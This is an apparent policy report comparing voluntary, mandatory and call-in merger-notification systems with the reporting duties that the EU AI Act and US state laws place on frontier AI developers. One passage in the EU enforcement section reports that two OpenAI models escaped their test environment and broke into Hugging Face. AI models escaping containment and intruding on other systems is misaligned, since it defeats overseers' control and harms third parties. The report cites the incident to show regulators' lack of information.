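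Companies file voluntarily so often partly because CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video equipment maker that it had bought in 2020. The law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* uses the order to show the value of getting clearance. In Britain, the five-year limit might have prevented the government from calling in a deal that old, unless the buyer had broken a duty to notify.

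The 2018 law also required CFIUS to set up a process for finding unreported deals. Treasury staff use news reports, commercial databases and tips from the public, much as the CMA's merger team does. They also receive classified reporting and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 the Treasury added an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate foreign investments. The table combines CFIUS's figures with those in Wiley's summary and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

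| Unreported deals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cases identified | Thousands | Thousands |
| Investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Formal inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |
| Other filings made after CFIUS got in touch | 5 | 2 |

The committee's earlier annual reports record 17 requests in 2020, 8 in 2021, 11 in 2022 and 13 in 2023. The search has produced only about a dozen requests a year, even though Congress gave CFIUS more staff for it. This may be because companies with risky deals now file without prompting, or because the team still misses the deals that companies hide most carefully. The federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 may explain the latest fall.

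Eleven filings are few compared with the 347 declarations and notices CFIUS handled in 2025, but CFIUS describes cases that start this way as among the most complex it considers. Selection explains part of this, as it does for the CMA's call-ins.

CFIUS has also begun to enforce the duty to file. In 2025 it formally found two breaches and was still investigating others, including some that the companies themselves had disclosed.

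### Why call-in powers spread across Europe

Most European competition authorities that adopted mixed systems already had mandatory filing, but they found that their turnover thresholds missed important purchases of young companies with few sales.

GRAIL, a developer of cancer tests, had no sales in Europe when Illumina agreed to buy it. The deal fell below the merger thresholds of the European Commission and every member state. The Commission reviewed it anyway under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission. The article was originally meant for countries without merger control. From 2021 the Commission encouraged countries to refer deals that they had no power to review under their own laws. France referred the GRAIL deal, and the Commission prohibited it in 2022.

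In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by encouraging and accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to examine the deal under their own law, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains. The ruling led seven countries to withdraw their requests for the Commission to review Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection AI, a chatbot developer. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and taken a licence to its models.

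But the judgment still lets a country refer a small deal that it can review under its own law, so a national call-in power can now bring a deal before the Commission as well. According to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, the Commission quickly began encouraging referrals based on such powers.

Some countries had already adopted call-in powers. Italy's dates from 2022, Ireland's from 2023 and Denmark's from July 2024, two months before the ruling. The ruling gave other governments a stronger reason to adopt them. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reports that nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are set to get them in the coming years, which would bring the total to 21 of the 27 member states.

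The call-in powers differ in scope. Italy's authority can require a filing if the deal poses a concrete risk to competition and either meets one of two national turnover tests or involves companies with combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion. Denmark's can do so if the companies have combined Danish turnover of at least 50 million kroner and the deal risks significant harm to competition. Ireland sets no minimum turnover, but its power covers only deals that could affect competition there.

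### Nvidia, Run:ai and the complaint about legal certainty

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in April 2024 to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides computing work among these chips. The price was about $700 million, but Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the companies did not have to notify the Commission. According to EU Reporter, Italy used its call-in power to require a filing and then referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission concluded that the deal raised no competition concerns in Europe and cleared it in December 2024.

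Although it had won approval, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral. In the notice of the case published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Nvidia objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and argues that the Commission misread the Illumina judgment. The underlying complaint is that thresholds should let companies know in advance which authority, if any, will review a deal. With a call-in power, companies can face a review even if their deal meets none of the thresholds. Under Article 22, a call-in by one country can also lead to a review covering much of Europe.

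Defenders of the powers can answer that Italy's discretion has limits. The authority can call in a deal only if it finds a concrete risk, the companies meet a turnover condition and no more than six months have passed since completion. Companies that are unsure can tell the authority about the deal, and they can challenge a call-in before the national courts. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, reports that judges pressed the company at a hearing in March on why it had not done so. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, defended referrals as a way for the Commission to keep checking deals that might cause harm.

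The alternative would be to lower the filing thresholds enough to catch deals for companies like Run:ai, which would also catch thousands of harmless deals. For a single country, a limited call-in power is surely the lighter burden. The complaint is stronger when many countries have such powers, because companies with customers across Europe may soon have to consider 21 of them, each with its own conditions and deadline. A speaker quoted by MLex called the result "a huge headache". The same problem would arise for AI if many countries each claimed the power to call in the same training run, but not if a single national authority did.

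### What the mixed systems have in common

These systems developed separately, in different areas of law, but they have much the same features. Each combines a narrow duty to file with a much wider power to call in cases the duty doesn't cover. Most limit how long that power lasts, and all give companies some way to find out their legal position.

| System | Who must file | What the authority can call in | Time limit on calling in |
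|---|---|---|---|
| UK, national security | Buyers of companies in 17 sectors, above set levels of control | Control of almost any company or asset linked to the UK | Six months after learning of the deal, and five years after completion |
| US, national security | Foreign buyers in some deals involving critical technologies or foreign governments | Any foreign investment within CFIUS's jurisdiction | None |
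| Italy, mergers | Companies above turnover thresholds | Smaller deals that pose a concrete risk | Six months after completion |
| Denmark, mergers | Companies above turnover thresholds | Smaller deals above a lower turnover limit | Normally three months, or up to six months after completion in special cases |
| Ireland, mergers | Companies above turnover thresholds | Smaller deals that may affect competition in Ireland | 60 working days |

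A narrow filing duty keeps down the number of harmless filings, but it will sometimes miss cases that matter, so it is workable only if the authority can call those cases in. Companies outside the duty then do not know whether they will be called in, so the law needs a time limit on the power and a way for companies to end the uncertainty sooner. The EU AI Act similarly combines a duty to notify above a compute threshold with a power for the Commission to designate other models.

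When the time limit starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Italy's six months run from completion, so the authority can no longer call in a small deal that the company has kept quiet for that long. Britain's limit starts only when the government learns of the deal, which suits training runs because they are hard to see from outside.

An answer is also more useful to a company if it binds the authority. Under the British Act, officials must either call in a notified deal or confirm that they will take no further action, and a CFIUS safe harbour gives similar protection. Companies can rely on the CMA's non-binding replies to briefing papers because of the CMA's record, but a new authority would probably have to offer binding answers to persuade companies to come forward.

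Britain and the United States both impose a duty to file, but they still rely on staff to look for unreported deals.

### Countries that stayed voluntary, and one that switched

New Zealand's Commerce Act of 1986 required companies to report mergers above a size threshold, but Parliament replaced this with voluntary clearance from 1991. Companies with harmless deals no longer had to file, and those that wanted certainty could still apply to the Commerce Commission. The argument for sparing companies from having to file is stronger than usual in a small economy with few large mergers, because officials and rivals tend to hear about the deals that matter.

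The system's weak point has been unreported mergers, which the commission, like the ACCC under Australia's old system, has had to go to court to stop. In 2025 the government announced plans to keep filing voluntary but give the commission stronger powers over these mergers, including a way to halt them while it investigates. This would bring New Zealand closer to the British model, whereas Australia responded to a similar weakness by making filing mandatory.

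Singapore introduced merger control in 2007 and also left filing to the companies. Its competition commission says it is likely to take an interest if the merged company would have at least 40 per cent of the market, or at least 20 per cent if the three largest companies together would have at least 70 per cent. These published figures help companies decide whether to file but don't oblige them to.

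The system's hardest test came in March 2018, when the ride-hailing company Uber sold its South-East Asian business to its main rival, Grab. The companies began transferring the business at once, without seeking clearance. The commission opened an investigation within days and imposed interim measures, but later found that the speed of the transfer had made it practically impossible to restore the earlier position. It also found that Grab's effective fares had risen by 10 to 15 per cent. In September 2018 it fined the two companies a combined total of about S$13 million and barred Grab from requiring drivers to work exclusively for it.

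According to the commission, the companies had agreed in advance how to share any competition fines. They expected regulatory trouble and went ahead, much as Illumina did with GRAIL. The sale was easy to detect because it was international news the day it happened. The commission had a call-in power and used it quickly, but without a suspensory rule it could act only after the companies had begun to combine. Similarly, a developer could release a model's weights in an afternoon, leaving a regulator to act only afterwards.

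Chile switched to mandatory filing in June 2017, under a 2016 law. The old system was voluntary, but it gave companies little certainty because it had no thresholds and no procedure designed for mergers. Anyone with a legitimate interest could bring a deal before the competition tribunal. In January 2011, when the airlines LAN and TAM were about to settle with the competition prosecutor over their merger, a consumer group took the case to the tribunal. The review lasted until September, when the tribunal approved the merger with conditions. Businesses as well as regulators therefore stood to gain from a formal system.

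Since 2017, companies in Chile have had to report deals above turnover thresholds and wait for clearance. The prosecutor can still investigate smaller deals for a year after completion, so Chile has a mixed system. Comparing the number of cases before and after 2017 wouldn't show whether the new system catches more harmful mergers, because the prosecutor reviewed different kinds of deal under the old and new procedures. The thresholds were easier to assess, and in 2019, after two years of filings, the prosecutor raised the one for combined sales by 39 per cent and the one for each company's own sales by 55 per cent. It kept the power to investigate the deals that no longer had to be reported.

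## Measuring compliance, avoidance and deterrence

Nobody can count the harmful mergers that companies never reported, or the ones they dropped because they expected an authority to object. The CMA's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017) points out that an authority may intervene rarely because it misses harmful mergers or because it deters them, so its own figures don't reveal either number.

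Researchers therefore measure something they can see and infer the rest.

| What researchers measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' and companies' accounts of past deals | Deals that ended before an authority heard of them | Whether those deals would have done harm |
| Mergers before and after a threshold change | How companies behave once a duty to file disappears | Whether the extra deals did harm |
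| Deal values just below a threshold | Companies shaping deals to avoid filing | Companies that hide deals in other ways |
| Prices or quality after mergers | Harm from completed deals | Deals that companies dropped |
| Fines | Breaches that an authority found | Breaches that nobody found |

### What British lawyers and companies reported

The OFT twice paid consultants to survey the people who plan mergers. In 2007 Deloitte carried out 30 interviews, then surveyed 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies by telephone. According to the lawyers, companies had abandoned about 8 per cent of proposed mergers on competition grounds, and modified about 7 per cent, before the OFT knew of them. The authorities took action against about 3 per cent. So for every merger that the authorities blocked or changed, companies had dropped or changed about five without being told to.

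This ratio depends heavily on who is asked. The companies said they had taken outside legal advice in only a quarter of the cases where they dropped or changed a merger on competition grounds. If the lawyers never saw the other three-quarters, the true ratio could be closer to 20 to one. VoxEU therefore calls five to one a lower bound. But the true ratio may be lower than that, because competition lawyers have some reason to overestimate how often their advice changes a deal.

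The second survey, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), covered more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones, but they reported only 33 relevant mergers. Companies had abandoned six of these (18 per cent) and modified five (15 per cent) before the OFT knew about them. With so few cases, the true share of abandoned mergers could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 35 per cent. Deloitte's 8 per cent falls inside that range, so the two surveys don't show that deterrence grew between 2007 and 2011.

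The estimates that 3 per cent (2007) and 9 per cent (2011) of uninvestigated completed mergers would have raised concerns also come from these studies. Chisholm and Heideman attribute part of the difference to method. Taken at face value, the 2007 figures suggest that the authorities missed about as many worrying mergers as they acted against, although a merger that raises concerns may turn out to be harmless.

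Deloitte also found that companies abandoned or modified 30 per cent of mergers in sectors where the Competition Commission had recently held an inquiry, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. Companies might well have taken more care after seeing a competitor investigated. But the 30 per cent is nine mergers out of 30, and the Commission tended to investigate sectors where mergers were already risky.

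Some of the abandoned mergers were presumably harmless. Deloitte asked lawyers and companies how often merger control discouraged beneficial deals, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (frequently). The average answer was 1.8 among lawyers and 1.9 among companies. The CMA has since called the two studies' estimates "reassuringly large", but conceded that they are old and imprecise, rely on what people say, and don't measure the harm avoided.

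### What happened when small American deals no longer had to be reported

In 2001 the United States raised its filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same, and the agencies could still investigate the newly exempt deals. Notifications fell by 70 per cent. Wollmann (2019) used this change in *Stealth Consolidation* to measure what companies do when they no longer have to file.

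Wollmann compared two groups of deals between 1994 and 2011. Companies had to report the larger deals for the whole period, while deals between the old and new thresholds became exempt partway through. Anything that affected mergers of all sizes, such as a recession, should show up in both groups. Within each group, Wollmann separated mergers of companies in the same industry from other mergers. An exemption saves every company the cost of filing, but it should appeal most to companies buying a competitor, because they have the most to fear from review.

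Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell from around 150 a year to almost none, according to the CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023). Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that mergers between competitors in this group rose by about 324 a year, or a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the sample. That is about two more such mergers for each investigation that no longer took place. The estimate barely changed when Wollmann excluded software companies, which made many of the exempt deals, or deals above $150 million, which are less comparable with small ones.

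Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but denies that anyone has shown them to be harmful. Wollmann identified competitors by four-digit industry codes, which are often far broader than the markets that competition authorities examine, so many of these firms may never have competed. In 52 of 80 price-fixing prosecutions in the 1970s, the market was less than a hundredth the size of the corresponding four-digit industry. The number of blocked mergers can't settle the matter either, because the agencies blocked only about 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it.

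Broad codes can't easily explain the result, though, because they were just as broad before 2001 and should blur the difference between the two kinds of merger rather than create one. Stapp's point about substitution is stronger. If companies bought small competitors instead of large ones to avoid filing, the number of exempt mergers would rise and the number in the comparison group would fall, exaggerating the effect. Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless deals that companies had previously avoided because a review would be slow or might go wrong. Wollmann makes no claim about whether the higher threshold was a mistake overall, since it also saved companies and the agencies money.

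Later work mostly supports the basic finding. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, named after the 1976 law that introduced mandatory notice, compares industries that the 2001 change affected more with those it affected less. It also links the change to a shift towards deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers. But it finds a shift towards larger deals too, which fits less well with a surge in small ones. Several other countries relaxed their rules after the United States did, and ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports signs of the same pattern in many of them.

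### Deals sized or kept quiet to avoid attention

If companies shape deals to avoid filing, deals should cluster just below the threshold. Wollmann didn't test for this at the 2001 threshold of $50 million because buyers and sellers like round numbers. The data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only 12 between $49.75 million and $49.95 million, so a cluster near the threshold would be weak evidence of avoidance. American law also forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid filing.

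*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) explains that the notification threshold has risen with the economy since 2005 and that most American mergers now fall below it. The threshold is usually not a round number, which makes clustering easier to detect. The post describes research by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, who found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the threshold. The buyers and their competitors tended to charge higher prices afterwards. In 2021, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found a similar cluster among drug companies that bought a competitor's project and then shut it down.

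*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that shares in the buyers and their competitors did better after deals below the threshold than after other deals. A merger that merely made the buyer more efficient should hurt its competitors, so their gains suggest that investors expected weaker competition. Investors may also have hoped that somebody would buy the competitors next.

A company can also avoid attention by disclosing less about a merger. In about 60 per cent of American mergers, the companies never published a price, so Wollmann's first study had to leave these deals out. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) examines them. Before 2001 their number rose and fell with the number of deals with a published price, but by 2011 it had grown by nearly 50 per cent relative to that group. Among deals without a published price, mergers between competitors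 also increased relative to other mergers after 2001, as they had among the newly exempt deals.

Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. Listed American companies must report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two purchases and announced that one cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices found this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required companies to report many of these deals.

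This is a problem for a voluntary regime that relies on the news, as Britain's does, because the companies with the most to hide will publish the least.

Public disclosure seems to deter some mergers even when companies don't have to notify the competition authorities. Listed companies in the United States must report a purchase to investors if it is large enough relative to their own assets. Barrios and Wollmann (2023) compared purchases just above and just below that threshold. The share of deals between competitors was lower just above it, but only among deals exempt from merger notification. This suggests that companies feared the agencies might learn of these deals from reports to investors.

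An authority can also order companies to list what they have bought. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded such a list, covering ten years, from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. It found hundreds of acquisitions that they had not reported. Many would have crossed the reporting threshold if the rules had counted debt and delayed payments to the sellers as part of the price. This is the closest any authority has come to a full count of unreported acquisitions, but it covers only five companies. The FTC also didn't ask whether the deals had harmed anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on Proposed Changes to the Premerger Notification Rules* stresses this omission in arguing against heavier filing requirements.

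### Whether unreported mergers do more harm

Two studies of American health care reach different conclusions. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes Wollmann's research on dialysis, where large chains have bought many small clinics. Mergers that were exempt from notification escaped enforcement almost completely, and the quality of care fell. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced roughly $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million.

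Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, studied 558 hospital mergers between 2009 and 2016. They identified the reported mergers from the FTC's own records rather than guessing from deal size. Prices rose by about 5 per cent on average after a merger, but they found no evidence that unreported mergers raised prices more than reported ones. They suggest that insurers or others may have alerted the agencies to worrying mergers whether or not the hospitals had reported them.

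The data cover only completed mergers, so they can't show how many mergers the duty to file discouraged. But if it had discouraged the worst ones, the reported mergers that remained should have been milder than the unreported ones, and they weren't.

The two results are compatible if a duty to file matters most where outsiders are unlikely to notice or complain. Insurers negotiate prices with hospitals and have the staff and the motive to object to a hospital merger, while the purchase of a single dialysis clinic is much easier to miss.

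### Fines for not filing and for closing early

Illumina's €432 million fine was exceptional. The other leading fines for gun-jumping (failing to file or taking control before clearance) are much smaller relative to the value of the deals.

| Company | What it did | Fine | Size of deal | Fine as share of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altice (EU, 2018) | Influenced the running of PT Portugal, a telecoms company, before clearance | €124.5 million, cut to about €115 million on appeal | €7.4 billion | 1.6% |
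| Canon (EU, 2019) | Used a temporary buyer to complete its purchase of Toshiba's medical business early | €28 million | €5.3 billion | 0.5% |
| ValueAct (US, 2016) | Bought shares in two oil-service companies without filing | $11 million | Over $2.5 billion | 0.4% |
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy (US, 2025) | Let the buyers direct EP's oil business during the waiting period | $5.7 million | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

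Even if a buyer expected to gain only 5 per cent of a deal's price, a fine on the American scale would have taken less than a tenth of that gain, and one like Altice's about a third. Since the buyer may also escape detection, fines of this size would rarely persuade it to file a harmful deal that review would block.

The fines look more substantial compared with what these companies gained from the breach. The European Commission approved the Altice and Canon deals, the first with conditions, so the companies gained only some months of control or an earlier payment by breaking the rules. A modest fine may be enough to stop a company from closing a harmless deal early, even if it does little to make a company notify a harmful one.

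The two systems also cap fines differently. The EU's limit is a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company. The American maximum is a daily amount, $53,088 in 2025, so a company that files a year late risks about $19 million whether its deal is worth $200 million or $20 billion. In Gonzalez and Benitez's model, this kind of cap makes fines too weak for the largest deals. American agencies usually don't fine a company for a first failure to file if it was an honest mistake and the company corrects it promptly.

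There is very little evidence on whether these fines persuade other companies to file. The research on merger deterrence that the CMA reviewed in 2017 is mostly about what happens after authorities block or alter mergers. One study of several countries, by Jo Seldeslachts, Joseph Clougherty and Pedro Pita Barros, found that a 10 per cent rise in blocked mergers led to 1.3 to 1.8 per cent fewer notifications later. Negotiated remedies had no clear deterrent effect. A fall in notifications could mean that companies had dropped harmful deals, harmless ones or both.

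Britain's national security regime shows that companies can comply in large numbers even when none are fined. In its latest year, it received only about one late application for every 27 mandatory notifications, although this leaves out companies that never came forward. The threat of having a deal voided probably encourages compliance more than the unused fines do.

### What the evidence says about voluntary and mandatory notice

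The United States in effect has a voluntary regime for mergers below its notification threshold, and Wollmann's results show what can happen when the authority hardly uses its powers. They are good evidence against relying on a call-in power without paying people to look for deals, but much weaker evidence about a system with a dedicated search team, like Britain's.

The British surveys suggest that a voluntary regime of that kind deters some mergers, but they don't show that it deters as many as a mandatory one would. A 2005 survey in the Netherlands, where filing is mandatory, found that companies had abandoned 6 per cent of the mergers they seriously considered and amended 12 per cent. Together these make 18 per cent, close to the 15 per cent reported by the lawyers Deloitte surveyed in Britain. A later Dutch survey found only 7 per cent among companies and 9 per cent among their advisers.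 The two Dutch surveys differ more from each other than the first does from the British one, so the way researchers ask the question may affect the results more than the filing rule does.

Some older studies question whether mandatory notice deters harmful mergers. In 1992 the economist Espen Eckbo used share prices to compare mergers in the United States and Canada, which had no merger review in the period studied, and found no sign that companies had proposed more harmful mergers in Canada. Eckbo and Peggy Wier had earlier examined 82 mergers between competitors to see whether mandatory notice, introduced in 1976, had helped the American agencies choose better cases. They concluded that the mergers the agencies challenged afterwards were, on average, efficient.

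These results are weak too. Few of the share-price movements that Eckbo and Wier measured among competitors were large enough to rule out chance. And if the new law had deterred the worst mergers, the ones left to challenge would have looked less harmful, which is what Eckbo and Wier found.

No study compares voluntary and mandatory notice while holding other factors constant. Countries that switch usually change much else at the same time, as Australia did. Chile's 2019 increase in its thresholds may offer a fairer test, because the prosecutor can still investigate the newly exempt deals. Researchers could compare deals of this kind before and after the change, as Wollmann did in the United States, but Chile's authority had reason to keep looking for them after they became exempt.

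## What AI developers must or may report now

Among the frontier AI laws of Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act makes a developer notify a government of a particular model because of the size of its training run. American state laws mostly make developers report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and controls severe risks. The US federal government relies on agreements with companies. People call all of this "reporting", but an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and a safety framework describes a company's general practice. Unlike a merger filing, which notifies an authority of a particular deal, neither notifies it that a particular training run is about to start.

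| Regime | Who reports | What, and when | To whom | Maximum penalty | What the authority can do without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | A model above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks of crossing the line or knowing that it will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Designate the model, demand information, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it |
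| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Serious incidents, within 15 days; large developers also report risks from internal use, usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Sue over a breach |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state; incidents, within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Sue over a breach |
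| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Disclosure to the state from 2027; safety framework and outside audit from 2028 | State authorities | Action by the attorney general | Sue over a breach |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Access to a "covered frontier model", up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Federal security agencies | None | Nothing under the order itself |

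### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The provider must then notify the European Commission and show that the model meets the condition.

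Under Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The last words could make the deadline much earlier. If the two weeks started when the model crossed the threshold, they would end on day 20 of the 58-day run worked out earlier. But a company that has reserved 50,000 chips for 58 days knows before training starts that its model will cross the threshold, so on this reading the two weeks would begin before the run does. The Act's recitals support this reading. They state that developers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

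The earlier deadline is harder to enforce. To show that a company notified late, the Commission would have to prove when the company knew its training run would reach the threshold, much as it had to establish when Electrabel gained control of the French power producer. A developer could also plan a run to stop just below the threshold and extend it later.

The Act also has a gap for models that a company uses only internally. It regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that it doesn't have to give notice of a model it hasn't decided to sell.

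Article 52 doesn't require a developer to pause training while the Commission reviews its notification. Among the merger regimes, Italy's is the most similar, since it requires companies to file but generally not to wait before completing the merger.

A company can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. This procedure is partly like an Australian notification waiver, because it lets officials release a harmless case that a numerical threshold has caught. But the ACCC must decide on a waiver within 25 business days, and Article 52 sets the Commission no deadline.

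If the European Commission learns of an unreported model that presents systemic risk, it may also designate that model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, as well as its training compute. Designation is therefore a kind of call-in power that can reach an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 puts no time limit on it. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

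### Enforcing the European duty

The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Tying the cap to turnover avoids the main weakness of fixed fines, though EU merger law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

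In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). These powers apply to what a company offers on the market. They don't clearly let the Commission halt a training run, even if it learns of the run in time, so early notice helps it prepare and press the developer more than it helps it forbid the run.

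The Commission must know that a model exists before it can designate it. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Only two people looked for unreported British mergers in 2017, but they could find most deals in the news.

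An incident just before the powers took effect showed how little information the Commission had. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

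Outsiders may eventually be able to help find unreported models. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. A rival or researcher who knew of a large model that wasn't on the list could tell the AI Office. A model's absence from the list wouldn't always mean a breach, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

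### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take above that threshold, but it doesn't require the company to tell the state that the run has started.

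Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

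The requirement closest to early warning covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries can cover models the public doesn't know about, but they describe risks from models the company is already using, so they arrive after much or all of the training is done.

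All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that learned someone had copied its weights would not have to report the theft as such until somebody was hurt, and by then the state could do little about the copy. Merger law would have a similar gap if companies had to report a deal only after prices had risen.

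Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, which can cost a large developer up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A fine of this size would hardly deter a company that had something serious to hide.

The law also doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services call in a model, demand further information about it or stop a run. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The source is a campaign group, but the text of the law supports the criticism. The law does protect whistleblowers. A developer can't punish safety staff for telling the attorney general about a breach of the law or a serious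 danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Merger authorities prefer thresholds based on turnover for much the same reasons.

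### Registration in New York, audits in Illinois

New York comes closer to a filing system. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

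New York registers developers rather than individual training runs, so a company with a current statement could probably start several runs without filing again. But the state's new office decides what information the statement must contain, so in principle it could ask companies to list their planned runs. That would give New York modest advance notice without a new law.

The rule is part of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) shows in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. At the time, the governor's office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version also lets the new office in the Department of Financial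 Services make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). The office could therefore change the reporting duties without waiting for the legislature, as British ministers can with their list of sensitive sectors.

Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that closely mirrors California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in January 2027. A year later, large developers must have a safety framework and an independent audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had wanted an audit requirement in the earlier laws too, but it was dropped. An auditor inside the company could find a training run or a risk that the developer had not disclosed. California's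 emergency office and its New York counterpart can't do that from the documents alone. How much the state learns from the audits will depend on what the auditors may see and whom they must tell.

Only the attorney general can enforce each of these three laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares them, defends their emphasis on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That consensus does not include notice of training runs. The omission is understandable if the main aim is to inform the public and hold companies to their own promises, but a state may not learn of a dangerous model until the developer releases it or something goes wrong.

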